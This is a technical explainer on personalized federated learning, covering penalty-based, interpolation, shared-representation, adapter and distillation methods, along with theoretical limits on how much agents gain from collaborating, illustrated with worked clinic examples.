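For the clinic with an average of 20 days and a global model of 24, the derivative is $(x-20)+\lambda(x-24)$. Setting it to zero gives $x=(20+24\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which puts a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the global model.

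| $\lambda$ | Weight on the global model | Personalized model (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 23 |
| very large | close to 1 | close to 24 |

Li and colleagues worked out the best $\lambda$ for this problem. Each agent has $n$ samples with variance $\sigma^2$, and the agents' true means scatter around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$. Then

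$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}.$$

Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of $\sigma=6$ days within a clinic, and the clinics' true means have a standard deviation of $\tau=2$ days. With nine patients, $\lambda^*=1$ and the clinic should estimate 22 days. With 36 patients and the same averages, $\lambda^*=1/4$ and it should estimate 20.8 days. The weight on the global model is $\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+\tau^2}$, the same tradeoff as in mixing two averages, with $\tau^2$ in place of the squared difference $D^2$. Li and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, no other method gives a more accurate estimate on average. As before, the agent has to know how much agents differ.

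In a model with many parameters, the penalty weights the global model differently in different directions, which is more useful than applying one weight to all parameters. Along a direction in which a quadratic loss has curvature $c$, the weight on the global model is $\lambda/(c+\lambda)$. An agent therefore stays close to its own value where its data determine a parameter precisely, because the curvature there is high, and moves close to the global model's value where its data contain little information.

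In each round, a participating agent receives $w$ and does two separate jobs. It takes ordinary FedAvg steps from $w$ and sends back the resulting update. It also improves its personalized model with steps

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\big(\nabla f_i(x_i)+\lambda(x_i-w)\big)$$

and keeps the result. The upload is the same as in standard federated learning, and any method for training the global model fits. The price is extra computation, plus storage, because an agent needs its personalized model from one round to the next. That is easy for a hospital and pointless for a phone that takes part once. Such a phone can wait until $w$ is finished and then minimise the penalised loss.

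Ditto also limits the damage when some agents are malicious. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, half the agents scaled up harmful updates so that they dominated the average. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the global model's accuracy for honest agents dropped to 27.5%, while Ditto stayed at 87.3%. Local training reached 87.6%, so the agents did slightly better without the corrupted global model. The agents picked $\lambda$ using their own held-out data, from a list that depended on whether the attack was strong, which they were assumed to know. Agents with fewer than four held-out examples used a fixed value, so the agents that need help most couldn't tune how much of it to take.

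A single centre is also a poor target when agents fall into groups. Suppose half the agents have a true mean of 0, half have 10, and $\sigma^2/n=1$. The global model is 5 and $\tau^2=25$, so the best weight on it is about 0.04, which removes only 4% of an agent's error. Pooling with 49 others in its own group would remove 98%.

### A global model chosen for the personalized ones

Ditto's global model is the one FedAvg would train if nobody personalized anything. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, used the same penalty but chose $w$ to suit the models that agents derive from it. Their method, pFedMe, solves

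$$\min_w\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F_i(w),\qquad F_i(w)=\min_{x_i}\Big\{f_i(x_i)+\frac\lambda2\|x_i-w\|^2\Big\}.$$

The function $F_i$, known as the Moreau envelope of $f_i$, is the lowest penalised loss that agent $i$ can reach from $w$. Its gradient is $\lambda(w-x_i)$, where $x_i$ solves the inner problem. The agent therefore finds its personalized model, moves its copy of $w$ a little towards it, and repeats both steps several times. It then sends the copy to the server and keeps the personalized model private.

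For $f_A(x)=x^2$, $f_B(x)=4(x-10)^2$ and $\lambda=2$, Ditto pulls both agents towards 8, so A ends at 4 with a loss of 16 and B at 9.6 with a loss of 0.6. In pFedMe, the centre $w$ settles at 6.2, so A ends at 3.1 with a loss of 9.5 and B at 9.2 with a loss of 2.4. The total loss falls from 16.6 to 11.8, mostly because B, which stays near its own optimum despite the penalty, no longer pulls the centre so far towards it.

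Dinh and colleagues showed that Per-FedAvg's single step solves the same inner problem with $f_i$ replaced by its tangent at $w$ and $\lambda=1/\alpha$. pFedMe uses $f_i$ itself, so an agent can take many inner steps and needs no second derivatives. But if the inner problem takes $K$ gradient steps, each agent computes $K$ times as much as in FedAvg. Solving the inner problem only roughly also leaves an error in $w$ that further rounds don't remove. For non-convex losses, the guarantee requires $\lambda$ to be more than twice $L$, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. A penalty that strong keeps each agent's model close to $w$, so the theory covers only mild personalization of neural networks.

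### Mixing a local model with the global one

An agent can also train two models and average them. In APFL, the method of Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, agent $i$ has a private model $v_i$ and predicts with

$$x_i=(1-a_i)\,v_i+a_i\,w.$$

It trains its copy of $w$ on its own data as in FedAvg and uploads only that copy. It trains $v_i$ to make the mixture good:

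$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-\eta\,(1-a_i)\,\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

Deng and colleagues bounded the mixture's expected loss by $2a_i^2G+2(1-a_i)^2H$, where $G$ grows with the distance between the agent's data distribution and the average one, and $H$ grows as the agent's own dataset shrinks. The bound is lowest at $a_i=H/(G+H)$, which has the same form as the best weight for mixing two averages.

The agent can't compute $G$, so it learns $a_i$ by gradient descent, like any other parameter. This is risky when the gradient comes from the same stored examples that $v_i$ trains on, because $v_i$ overfits them and the learned weight then tends to favour $v_i$.

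A second difficulty is that $v_i$ can cancel the global model if it can take any value. With A's optimum at 0, $w=5$ and $a_A=0.5$, training drives $v_A$ to $-5$, and the mixture reaches 0, where local training would have put it. Li and colleagues pointed out that interpolation methods in general can reduce to local training without further constraints. The weight still affects the speed, because a step on $v_i$ moves the mixture by $\eta(1-a_i)^2$ times the gradient. With $a_i=0.9$, the mixture moves at 1% of normal speed. APFL then acts like slow fine-tuning, and what the agent keeps from the others depends on when it stops training.

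Deng and colleagues prove that $x_i$ approaches the agent's optimum, up to an error proportional to $a_i^2$ and to the heterogeneity. For strongly convex losses, their sharper version of this result holds only when $a_i$ is at most about $0.1\,\mu/L$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss and $L$ the largest. The global model can therefore get at most about a tenth of the weight, and far less when $L$ is much larger than $\mu$.

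### Sharing the lower layers

So far the agents have shared a model of full size. But two hospitals that disagree about what counts as urgent may still need the same edges, textures and shapes from a scan. A network's lower layers turn the input into such features, called a *representation*, and its last layer, the *head*, turns the features into an answer. FedRep, introduced by Collins and colleagues, shares the representation $\phi$ and gives every agent a private head $h_i$:

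$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\min_{h_i}\;f_i(h_i,\phi).$$

In each round, a participating agent freezes $\phi$ and trains its head for many steps, then freezes the head and trains $\phi$ for a few. It then uploads $\phi$, and the server averages the uploaded versions. The earlier method FedPer (2019) used the same split but trained both parts at once. In simulations, Collins and colleagues found that fitting the head accurately before updating $\phi$ matters. When they replaced the exact best head with one or ten gradient steps, the representation no longer improved properly as more agents joined.

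Suppose two agents use linear models, and their labels depend on the same weighted sum of the inputs, multiplied by $+1$ for one agent and $-1$ for the other. The best single model averages the two factors and predicts 0 for every input. If the agents share the weighted sum but keep private heads, both help to learn the sum and each applies its own sign.

Sharing a representation can greatly reduce the number of examples each agent needs. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, inputs have $d=1{,}000$ coordinates, and the useful features are $k=5$ weighted sums of those coordinates. An agent training alone has to learn 1,000 coefficients and needs about as many examples. Agents training together have to learn 5,000 numbers for the representation, or five per agent, and each agent has to learn five more for its head. This count is a rough guide. Collins and colleagues proved that, for fixed $k$, each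 of $N$ agents needs a number of examples proportional to $d/N+\log N$, compared with $d$ for local training. A new agent that uses the finished representation needs only about $k$ examples.

The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise, that all agents' inputs are similarly distributed, that the heads differ enough to reveal every feature, and that each agent's answer depends only on the $k$ shared features. If an agent needs a feature that the shared layers discard, its head cannot recover it. The linear version begins with each agent sending the sum of $y^2xx^\top$ over its examples $x$ and labels $y$. Collins and colleagues consider this harmless to privacy, but if an agent has only one example, the sum reveals $x$ up to sign and scale. The version they used on real data starts from random parameters instead.

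On the two-class CIFAR-10 task where each agent had 500 photographs, FedRep reached 87.7% accuracy, below local training's 89.8%. When 1,000 agents had 50 photographs each, FedRep reached 83.3% and local training 78.3%. On handwritten letters, with an average of 148 examples per agent, FedRep reached 78.6% and local training 60.9%. FedRep thus helps most where local data are scarce for the task, as the bias and variance calculation predicts.

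### Private adapters for language models

Most agents don't have the computing power or bandwidth to retrain or upload a whole large language model. They can use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small correction $BA$ to a large weight matrix $W$. The inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$ is small and is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix and rank 8, the correction has 12,288 parameters, while $W$ has 589,824. Usually the agents keep the large model frozen and train only the corrections, called *adapters*.

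Several recent designs apply the older ideas to adapters. *Personalized Federated Fine-tuning for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) combines an adapter shared by all agents with a second one for each agent. *SDFLoRA* (2026) splits each agent's adapter into a shared module and a private module, and the server averages only the shared one. In *FedLAFP* (2026), every adapted layer has a shared branch and a private branch, and each agent keeps its own weights for combining them, much as in APFL. *FedALT* (2025) drops the averaged global model because averaging adapters lets dissimilar agents interfere with each other. Instead, each agent trains its own adapter alongside a frozen one that carries knowledge from the other agents.

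*FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) has agents share only some of the adapters they train. In the attention layers of a language model, the query matrix helps determine which words the model attends to, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. The researchers observed that adapters on the value matrices converged much faster than those on the query matrices, so agents train both but send only the value adapters. Sending only the value adapters cut communication by up to 7.8 times, with similar or better results.

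*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement. Agents train both the large model and their adapters, but share only the large model. The language model learns people's preferences from pairs of answers in which a person chose one over the other. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A doctor in intensive care and someone comparing restaurants will prefer different answers, and a single model would average their preferences.

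In each round of their method, pFedDPO, an agent loads the current shared model, attaches its stored adapter, and takes a few gradient steps on both. It uploads the change in the shared model and keeps the adapter. The idea is that the adapter absorbs what is peculiar to the agent, so the updates to the shared model agree better. Let $\kappa^2$ be the average squared distance between the agents' gradients and their mean. Jiang and Sarkar's convergence bound replaces the single-model term

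$$16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa^2\quad\text{by}\quad 16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2+C\varepsilon_\phi.$$

Here $E$ is the number of local steps, $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is the disagreement that remains after the adapters are applied, and $\varepsilon_\phi$ measures how far the adapters are from fully trained. A smaller step size shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, so when the step size is small, the adapters must be nearly converged for the bound to improve.

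The experiment trained five agents, each with 120 preference pairs, using rank-8 adapters on DistilGPT-2, a small model of about 82 million parameters. Training ran for 80 rounds of three local steps each. The agents preferred the right answer in 30% to 60% of their pairs at the start and 75% to 85% at the end, with a final mean of about 80%. Disagreement among the gradients fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200, partly because training was converging anyway. Rank 4 gave the highest accuracy, about 82%, and rank 16 the lowest, but all ranks were within a few points of each other.

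These results are weaker evidence for private adapters than they look. The accuracies were measured on the pairs each agent trained on, not on new ones. The single shared model reached comparable accuracy, and pFedDPO's advantage was a smaller gradient, which matters for convergence but which a user wouldn't notice. pFedDPO was not compared with local training. Because the whole shared model is sent in every round, the design also loses LoRA's saving in communication.

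### Agents with different architectures

None of these methods works as it stands when the agents' networks differ in architecture, because the server can't average their parameters. But image classifiers with different architectures can still score the same picture, and agents can compare the scores. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) uses this approach for companies and hospitals that design their own models and don't want to reveal them. It needs a public dataset that all agents can use.

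1. Each agent trains its model on the public data and then on its private data.
2. Each agent scores a sample of the public examples, giving a number for every class, and sends the scores to the server.
3. The server averages the scores and sends back the average.
4. Each agent trains its model to reproduce the average scores.
5. Each agent trains for a few more passes on its private data, and the agents repeat the cycle from step 2.

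Agents keep their data, parameters and architecture private. Upload size depends on the number of public examples and classes, not on model size, an advantage that *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications* (2020) also points out.

Li and Wang tested ten agents, each with a different network. In one test the public data were CIFAR-10, and each agent had a small private set from CIFAR-100, which has finer classes. Across their tests, accuracy was on average about 20% higher than without collaboration and only a few percent lower than if the agents had pooled their private data. The agents had also trained on the public data in the baseline without collaboration, so the gain came from exchanging scores.

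In the harder version, each agent saw only one kind of animal or object from each broad category, such as wolves for large carnivores, and then had to recognise lions too. This tests whether knowledge transfers between models, but every agent has the same goal, so it doesn't show how an agent would do on its own distribution. When agents' distributions differ, averaging scores brings back the bias of averaging models. If one person finishes "see you at the" with "gym" and another with "office", the average prediction is an even split. Step 4 trains both models towards that split, and step 5 can only partly correct this.

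The method also needs public data similar enough to the private task for the scores to be useful. Weak models can make the average less accurate, so Li and Wang gave two weaker networks slightly less weight in the CIFAR tests. Accuracy sometimes dropped for a few rounds, which they controlled by making fewer passes over private data and using larger batches in step 4. Later methods choose whose predictions an agent should trust for each example.

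### Language models that learn from each other's answers

Language models can exchange whole answers because any of them can read text that another has written. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train different models together on mathematics problems. Each model writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind then makes a model more likely to repeat answers that scored above its average and less likely to repeat the others. Writing and checking answers takes most of the computation, but each model normally learns only from its own answers.

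The agents here differ in ability, size and style, but they have the same goals because they work on the same problems with the same checker. Their answers aren't private either. Even so, every model did worse when the agents simply pooled their answers than when it trained alone. The new method, HACPO, makes four corrections.

The first concerns the average that each model's answers are compared with. Suppose one model solves 60% of the problems and the other 30%. Against a pooled average of 45%, the strong model's typical answer looks better than it is, and the weak model's looks worse. HACPO rescales the other model's rewards by the ratio of the two success rates. The weak model's 30% then counts as 60% when computing the strong model's average, so the strong model is compared with 60% and the weak model with 30%.

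The second correction uses the same ratio to set collaboration weights, which control how much each model learns from the other. The strong model's answers get a weight of 2 in the weak model's training, and the weak model's answers get a weight of 0.5 in the strong model's training.

The third deals with style. For each answer from another model, HACPO compares the learner's probability of writing it with the original writer's, averaged over the *tokens* (the word pieces that models read and write). If the learner would be less likely to write the answer, it counts for less, and an adjustable exponent can reduce its weight further. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the learner first converts the answer into its own tokens. For answers of about 700 tokens, the token counts from the Qwen and Llama families differed by only 4%.

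Finally, HACPO limits how much this probability ratio can affect an update. For answers from other models, it allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.0, and it raises the lower limit during each training step so that these answers don't dominate the later updates. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits, training became very unstable.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks for two of the trained pairs. The models trained alone use a standard method called GSPO, and in the "double" column each of them writes twice as many answers.

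| Model | Before training | Alone | Alone, double | Pooled answers | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (its partner) | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.8 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (its partner) | 41.2 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |

Pooling without corrections left Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost ten points below where it had started, a clear case of negative transfer. With HACPO, every model in the table did better than when it trained alone and wrote twice as many answers. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.6 points over these doubled runs across three pairs, including one that joined Qwen with Llama. However, HACPO's gain for Qwen3-4B falls from 6.4 points to 3.8 when the baseline is GRPO, another single-model method, which took the model to 71.7%.

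The stronger partner improved too, although less in the first pair. In the second, the 1.7B model did better than the 4B model on 627 of 7,424 problems, about 8%, so the larger model could still learn from its answers. The smaller model also gained more when both trained, averaging 49.3%, compared with 45.2% when the larger model stayed frozen.

Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families together. The models scored 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 points higher than when each trained alone on three times as many answers. The researchers have not yet tried more than three models, because of the computation and the changes to their training software that this would require.

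## How large can the gain from collaboration be?

Some agents in these experiments gained several points from collaboration and others lost, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the partners. Even and colleagues asked how much any method could gain, given how far apart the agents are.

### Counting the useful partners

Let $x_j^*$ be the model that minimises agent $j$'s local objective. If agent $i$ used it instead of its own best model, it would suffer an extra loss

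$$b_{ij}=f_i(x_j^*)-f_i(x_i^*).$$

Suppose agent $i$ wants a model whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $N_i(\varepsilon)$ be the number of agents, including $i$ itself, with $b_{ij}\le\varepsilon$. Even and colleagues proved that collaboration can divide the number of samples per agent by at most $N_i(\varepsilon)$, up to constants, however large the federation is. For smooth, strongly convex losses and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an agent alone needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ samples, and with partners each agent still needs on the order of $\sigma^2/(\varepsilon N_i(\varepsilon))$. For losses that are only convex, $1/\varepsilon^2$ replaces $1/\varepsilon$.

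Suppose 100 clinics each want to estimate the share of their patients who recover within a month. The true shares $p_i$ run from 0 to 1, one percentage point apart. With the squared loss $f_i(x)=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(x-\xi)^2]$, where $\xi$ is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 otherwise, the extra loss is $b_{ij}=(p_i-p_j)^2/2$. The table is for the clinic with $p_i=0.5$. After $K$ patients, that clinic's own average has an expected extra loss of $1/(8K)$, which gives the fourth column. The last column divides by $N_i(\varepsilon)$ and ignores constants.

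| Target $\varepsilon$ | As an error in the share | Other clinics with $b_{ij}\le\varepsilon$ | Patients needed alone | Patients per clinic at the full speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 points | 40 | 6 | under 1 |
| 0.002 | 6 points | 12 | 63 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 2 points | 4 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.00002 | 0.6 points | 0 | 6,250 | 6,250 |

Collaboration helps a lot when the clinic needs only a rough answer. As the target $\varepsilon$ decreases, more of the other clinics become too different to help, and below $\varepsilon=0.00005$ even the nearest neighbour is too different. A clinic near either end of the range has about half as many partners as one in the middle, because all of its partners lie on one side.

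As the target $\varepsilon$ shrinks, an agent loses potential partners faster when agents differ in more ways. If the loss grows with the squared distance between agents, and agents are spread over $k$ independent dimensions, the share of them close enough to collaborate with is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. When the target shrinks by a factor of 100, the number of partners falls by a factor of 10 in one dimension and 10,000 in four. A large enough population can make up for this. For a continuum of agents that each draw at most one sample, Even and colleagues showed that the agents can still reach any target on average, provided they know how far apart they are.

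### Why no method can do better

The example of the clinics also shows why the limit holds. Suppose clinic $i$ knows that its share is either $m-\delta$ or $m+\delta$, with $\delta=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Any single estimate has an extra loss of at least $\delta^2/2=\varepsilon$ in one of the two cases, so to do better the clinic has to find out which case it is in.

If another clinic's share is $m$ in both cases, its extra loss $b_{ij}$ is exactly $\varepsilon$, and its patients look the same in either case, so they provide no evidence about which one holds. Only clinics whose shares change with clinic $i$'s can help. Telling apart two means that differ by $2\delta$ takes about $\sigma^2/\delta^2=\sigma^2/(2\varepsilon)$ samples, all of which must come from these close clinics. If there are $N_i$ of them, each must supply on the order of $\sigma^2/(\varepsilon N_i)$ samples.

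Even and colleagues proved the general result with Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify the right one of several possibilities from noisy data. They assumed that the method knows all the $b_{ij}$, so the limit applies even to agents that know exactly whom to trust. They also assumed a triangle inequality, $b_{ij}\le b_{ik}+b_{kj}$, which squared differences like those of the clinics violate. *On Sample Optimality in Personalized Collaborative and Federated Learning*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2022, instead requires the inequality for distances between data distributions. For the clinics that distance is $|p_i-p_j|$, which satisfies the inequality.

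This is a worst-case limit, and a particular federation can do better. The middle clinic could average all 100 clinics and get almost exactly 0.5, because the errors on the two sides cancel, but it would have to know that the others lie symmetrically around it. With extra information of this kind, such as estimates of each helper's bias, agents can sometimes gain from distant partners too.

### Reaching the limit by filtering

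A simple rule reaches this limit, up to constants. Agent $i$ trains on the plain average of the gradients from all agents with $b_{ij}<\varepsilon/2$. This average is still biased, but the bias adds at most about $\varepsilon/2$ to the loss, and the variance falls in proportion to the number of agents included. An agent that keeps training has to lower the threshold $\varepsilon/2$ as it goes, and Even and colleagues show that doing so in stages loses only a constant factor.

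The constants are not negligible. The lower limit on samples is based on the number of agents with $b_{ij}$ up to $4\varepsilon$, whereas the filter admits only agents with $b_{ij}$ up to $\varepsilon/2$. For the middle clinic at $\varepsilon=0.02$, 81 agents fall within the first threshold and 29 within the second.

### The all-for-all algorithm

The all-for-all update, $x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\sum_jW_{ij}g_j$, spares the agents from computing gradients at all their partners' models. The remaining question is which $W$ to use.

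It is tempting to put the filter weights $\lambda_{ij}$ directly into $W$. Even and colleagues instead use

$$W=\Lambda\Lambda^\top,\qquad W_{ij}=\sum_k\lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the matrix of filter weights and each of its rows sums to 1. To see where this comes from, imagine a set of auxiliary models $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let each agent's model be a weighted average of them, $x_i=\sum_k\lambda_{ik}y_k$. The agents then minimise the sum of their losses over the auxiliary models. By the chain rule, the gradient for $y_k$ is $\sum_j\lambda_{jk}g_j$. When each $y_k$ takes a step against it, agent $i$'s model moves by

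$$-\eta\sum_k\lambda_{ik}\sum_j\lambda_{jk}g_j=-\eta\sum_jW_{ij}g_j,$$

which is the all-for-all update. The agents never need to store the auxiliary models.

Take three clinics with shares 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and suppose that the filter accepts a difference of 0.1 but not 0.2. The middle clinic then uses all three, and each outer clinic uses itself and the middle one:

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ 0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac13&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac13&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

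The first row of $W$ sums to 13/12. Clinic 1 also uses gradients from clinic 3 with a weight of 1/4, although its own filter rejected them. Both clinics build their models partly from $y_2$, so a gradient from clinic 3 changes $y_2$ and therefore clinic 1's model. A row sum above 1 means that the agent relies on auxiliary models that many others also use, and those models receive more gradient per step. Agent $i$ still mixes the others' objectives with the weights $\lambda_{ij}$, which sum to 1.

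The same construction gives a short argument for the size of the bias. Set every auxiliary model $y_k$ to agent $k$'s best model. Because $f_i$ is convex, agent $i$'s extra loss is then at most $\sum_k\lambda_{ik}b_{ik}$, and the optimal auxiliary models do at least as well on average. The guarantee for smooth, strongly convex losses after $K$ steps is, with constants and logarithms omitted,

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i^*)\big)\;\lesssim\;F^0e^{-K/2\kappa}+\frac{L\sigma^2}{\mu^2K}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}^2+\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}b_{ij}.$$

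Here $F^0$ is the average extra loss at the start, $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature, and $\kappa=L/\mu$. The middle term is variance and the last is bias. The bias depends only on how well one agent's best model works for another, so two agents can collaborate even if their gradients differ greatly at models far from their optima. Filtering for a single agent needs the stricter condition that the difference between gradients is bounded at every model.

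In exchange, the guarantee covers only the average over agents. The number of samples needed is multiplied by the average of $1/N_i(\varepsilon)$. For the 100 clinics at $\varepsilon=0.02$, this gives a speedup of about 35, and every clinic has at least 20 partners. In a federation of 99 identical agents and one outlier, the same formula gives a 50-fold speedup, although the outlier gains nothing. Even and colleagues point out this weakness. They also note that $W$ is symmetric, so an agent that sends its gradients to another can expect help in return.

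They tested the algorithm on 100 agents much like the clinics, with shares drawn at random between 0 and 1 and 1,000 samples each. It improved faster than local training at first and, unlike the single shared model, kept approaching each agent's own mean. The single model's extra loss can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, while local training reaches about 0.00008 after 1,000 samples. At that level an agent has only two or three useful neighbours, so almost all the benefit of collaboration comes early.

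Even and colleagues then gave the algorithm wrong values of $b_{ij}$ by shifting each agent's apparent share by a random amount of up to 0.02, 0.08, 0.18, 0.32 or 0.5. Shifts of up to 0.18 hurt performance little. With the two largest shifts, the early speedup remained and later results were worse, though still better than both local training and the single model over the range tested. A random shift of up to 0.18 has about the same variance as an average over 15 samples, so agents may not need to know much about each other to collaborate usefully. The test was easier than practice in one respect, because the errors in $b_{ij}$ were independent of the training data. When an agent estimates $b_{ij}$ from its training samples, the same sampling error affects both its model and its choice of partners.

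### If the agents know only how spread out they are

The limit and the algorithm both assume that someone supplies $b_{ij}$ for every pair. The theorem of the alternative by Chen and colleagues uses one number for the whole federation, the spread $R$ of the agents' best models around their centre. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), a revised text of that paper, gives three further conditions: the losses are bounded, the gradient noise at the optimum is limited, and all the constants that describe the losses are of ordinary size. With $N$ agents and $n$ samples each, no method can guarantee an average extra loss below the order of

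$$\min\Big(\frac1n,\,R^2\Big)+\frac1{nN}.$$

FedAvg achieves $R^2+1/(nN)$ and local training achieves $1/n$, so one of them always matches the limit.

This gives a much more pessimistic answer for the clinics than the pairwise count does. Their shares have a variance of 1/12 around the centre, and a single patient's outcome has an average variance of 1/6, so the two methods do equally well at about two patients per clinic. Beyond that, local training is optimal up to constants. Yet the middle clinic can reach $\varepsilon=0.002$ with about 5 patients per clinic instead of 63 if it knows which clinics are near it. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers the hardest federation with a given spread.

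The researchers warn that the constants their analysis leaves out are crucial in practice, and suggest FedAvg and local training only as starting points. In the published version, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call the result an "approximate alternative" and add that FedAvg followed by fine-tuning is also optimal in the worst case under further conditions. For models kept near a shared centre by a penalty, the 2021 text proves optimality when the agents are nearly identical or very different, but not in between. The researchers suspect this gap comes from their proof technique.

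### If agents must find their partners themselves

Estimating a helper's bias is in general at least as hard as solving the problem alone, but it can be easier when there is a gap between groups of agents. In the published version, Even and colleagues studied linear regression with $M$ clusters of $C$ agents each. Agents in the same cluster have the same average data statistics, and the averages of different clusters are at least $\Delta$ apart. Each agent computes its average statistics from $S$ samples and partners with all agents whose averages are close to its own. It then runs the all-for-all algorithm on its other $K$ samples. $S$ must be about $\nu^2d_{\text{eff}}/\Delta^2$, where $\nu^2$ is the largest variance of the statistics in any direction and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of directions in which they vary appreciably.

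When there is a gap between clusters, an agent only has to decide which one it belongs to, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on the target $\varepsilon$. If the clusters are large enough, a bounded number of samples per agent is enough for any target, and the speedup is proportional to the cluster size, as if the agents had known their clusters. For two clusters of clinics with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the averages over 50 patients would differ by about six standard errors. The evenly spread clinics have no such gap.

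Later results follow the same pattern. *Computationally Efficient Laplacian CL-colME* (2026) studies agents that receive one number at a time and estimate their own mean, without knowing how many groups there are or which agents belong to each. *Harnessing Data from Clustered LQR Systems* (2025) studies agents that learn to control similar machines. An agent in a cluster of $C$ agents has an error of about $1/\sqrt{TC}$ after $T$ samples, even though it must discover its cluster. Other recent work assumes a common centre instead of clusters. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error and whose preferences are normally distributed around a shared average. It gives a lower bound on their losses and an algorithm that matches it. Zhang and Azizan's method adapts to an unknown degree of heterogeneity. It is linearly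 faster when agents are similar and never worse than local training.

Unlike local training, collaboration requires communication, which also limits the gain. In *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse how much accuracy agents can gain from more communication when they learn a global model and local models together.

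### When data alone cannot identify the good partners

Without such structure, an agent may be unable to tell which partners are good. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved this for classification in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, under assumptions that look favourable to collaboration. All agents have the same best classifier $h^*$ and differ only in which inputs they see and how noisy their labels are.

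Write $E_i(h)$ for how much more often a classifier $h$ errs on agent $i$'s data than $h^*$ does. A number $\rho_j$, the *transfer exponent*, measures how useful agent $j$ is to agent $i$:

$$E_i(h)\le C\,E_j(h)^{1/\rho_j}.$$

With $\rho_j=1$, a sample from $j$ is about as useful as one of the agent's own. With $\rho_j=2$, 10,000 samples from $j$ are about as useful as 100 of the agent's own. With $\rho_j=\infty$, samples from $j$ may be useless. A second number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes the label noise. For every classifier $h$, the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree must be at most a constant times $E_j(h)^\beta$ on each agent's data. At $\beta=1$ the right label is always clearly more likely than the wrong one, and at $\beta=0$ there is no restriction.

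Suppose $\beta<1$, each of $N$ helpers has $n<2/\beta-1$ samples, and agent $i$ has $n_0$ of its own. If $N$ is large enough, no method that sees only the data can guarantee an error below the order of $n_0^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, which agent $i$ could guarantee alone. But given a ranking of the helpers by usefulness, a simple method can reach any target error if there are enough helpers. The ranking can be approximate as long as it separates the helpers worth using from the rest.

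As a simplified example of the problem, suppose 100 agents have three correct labels each, and a million others have three labels each that are coin flips. About 125,000 of the noisy agents have three correct labels by chance, and about 125,000 have three wrong ones. The difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of 500, which is large enough to hide the 100 good agents. Anyone who knew which agents were good would have 300 correct labels.

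With 50 labels each, the good agents would be easy to identify, because a coin-flipping agent would almost never have 50 identical labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's proof does not rule out that more data per agent would solve the problem. For $\beta=1/2$, it allows only one or two samples per helper.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, ruled out this workaround by making the good agents' labels noisy too. Their result holds for any number $n$ of samples per agent, but it requires at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ agents. For $\beta=1/2$ that is $n^n$, or ten billion agents with ten samples each. Ten million phones would be enough only if each had at most seven samples.

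In this construction, the agents can still gain from one another, but much less than if they knew whom to use. Of the ten billion agents above, about 4.6 million are good, but up to constants, the best possible method does only as well as if it had identified 100,000 of them. Hanneke and Xu showed that pooling all the data comes close to this optimum.

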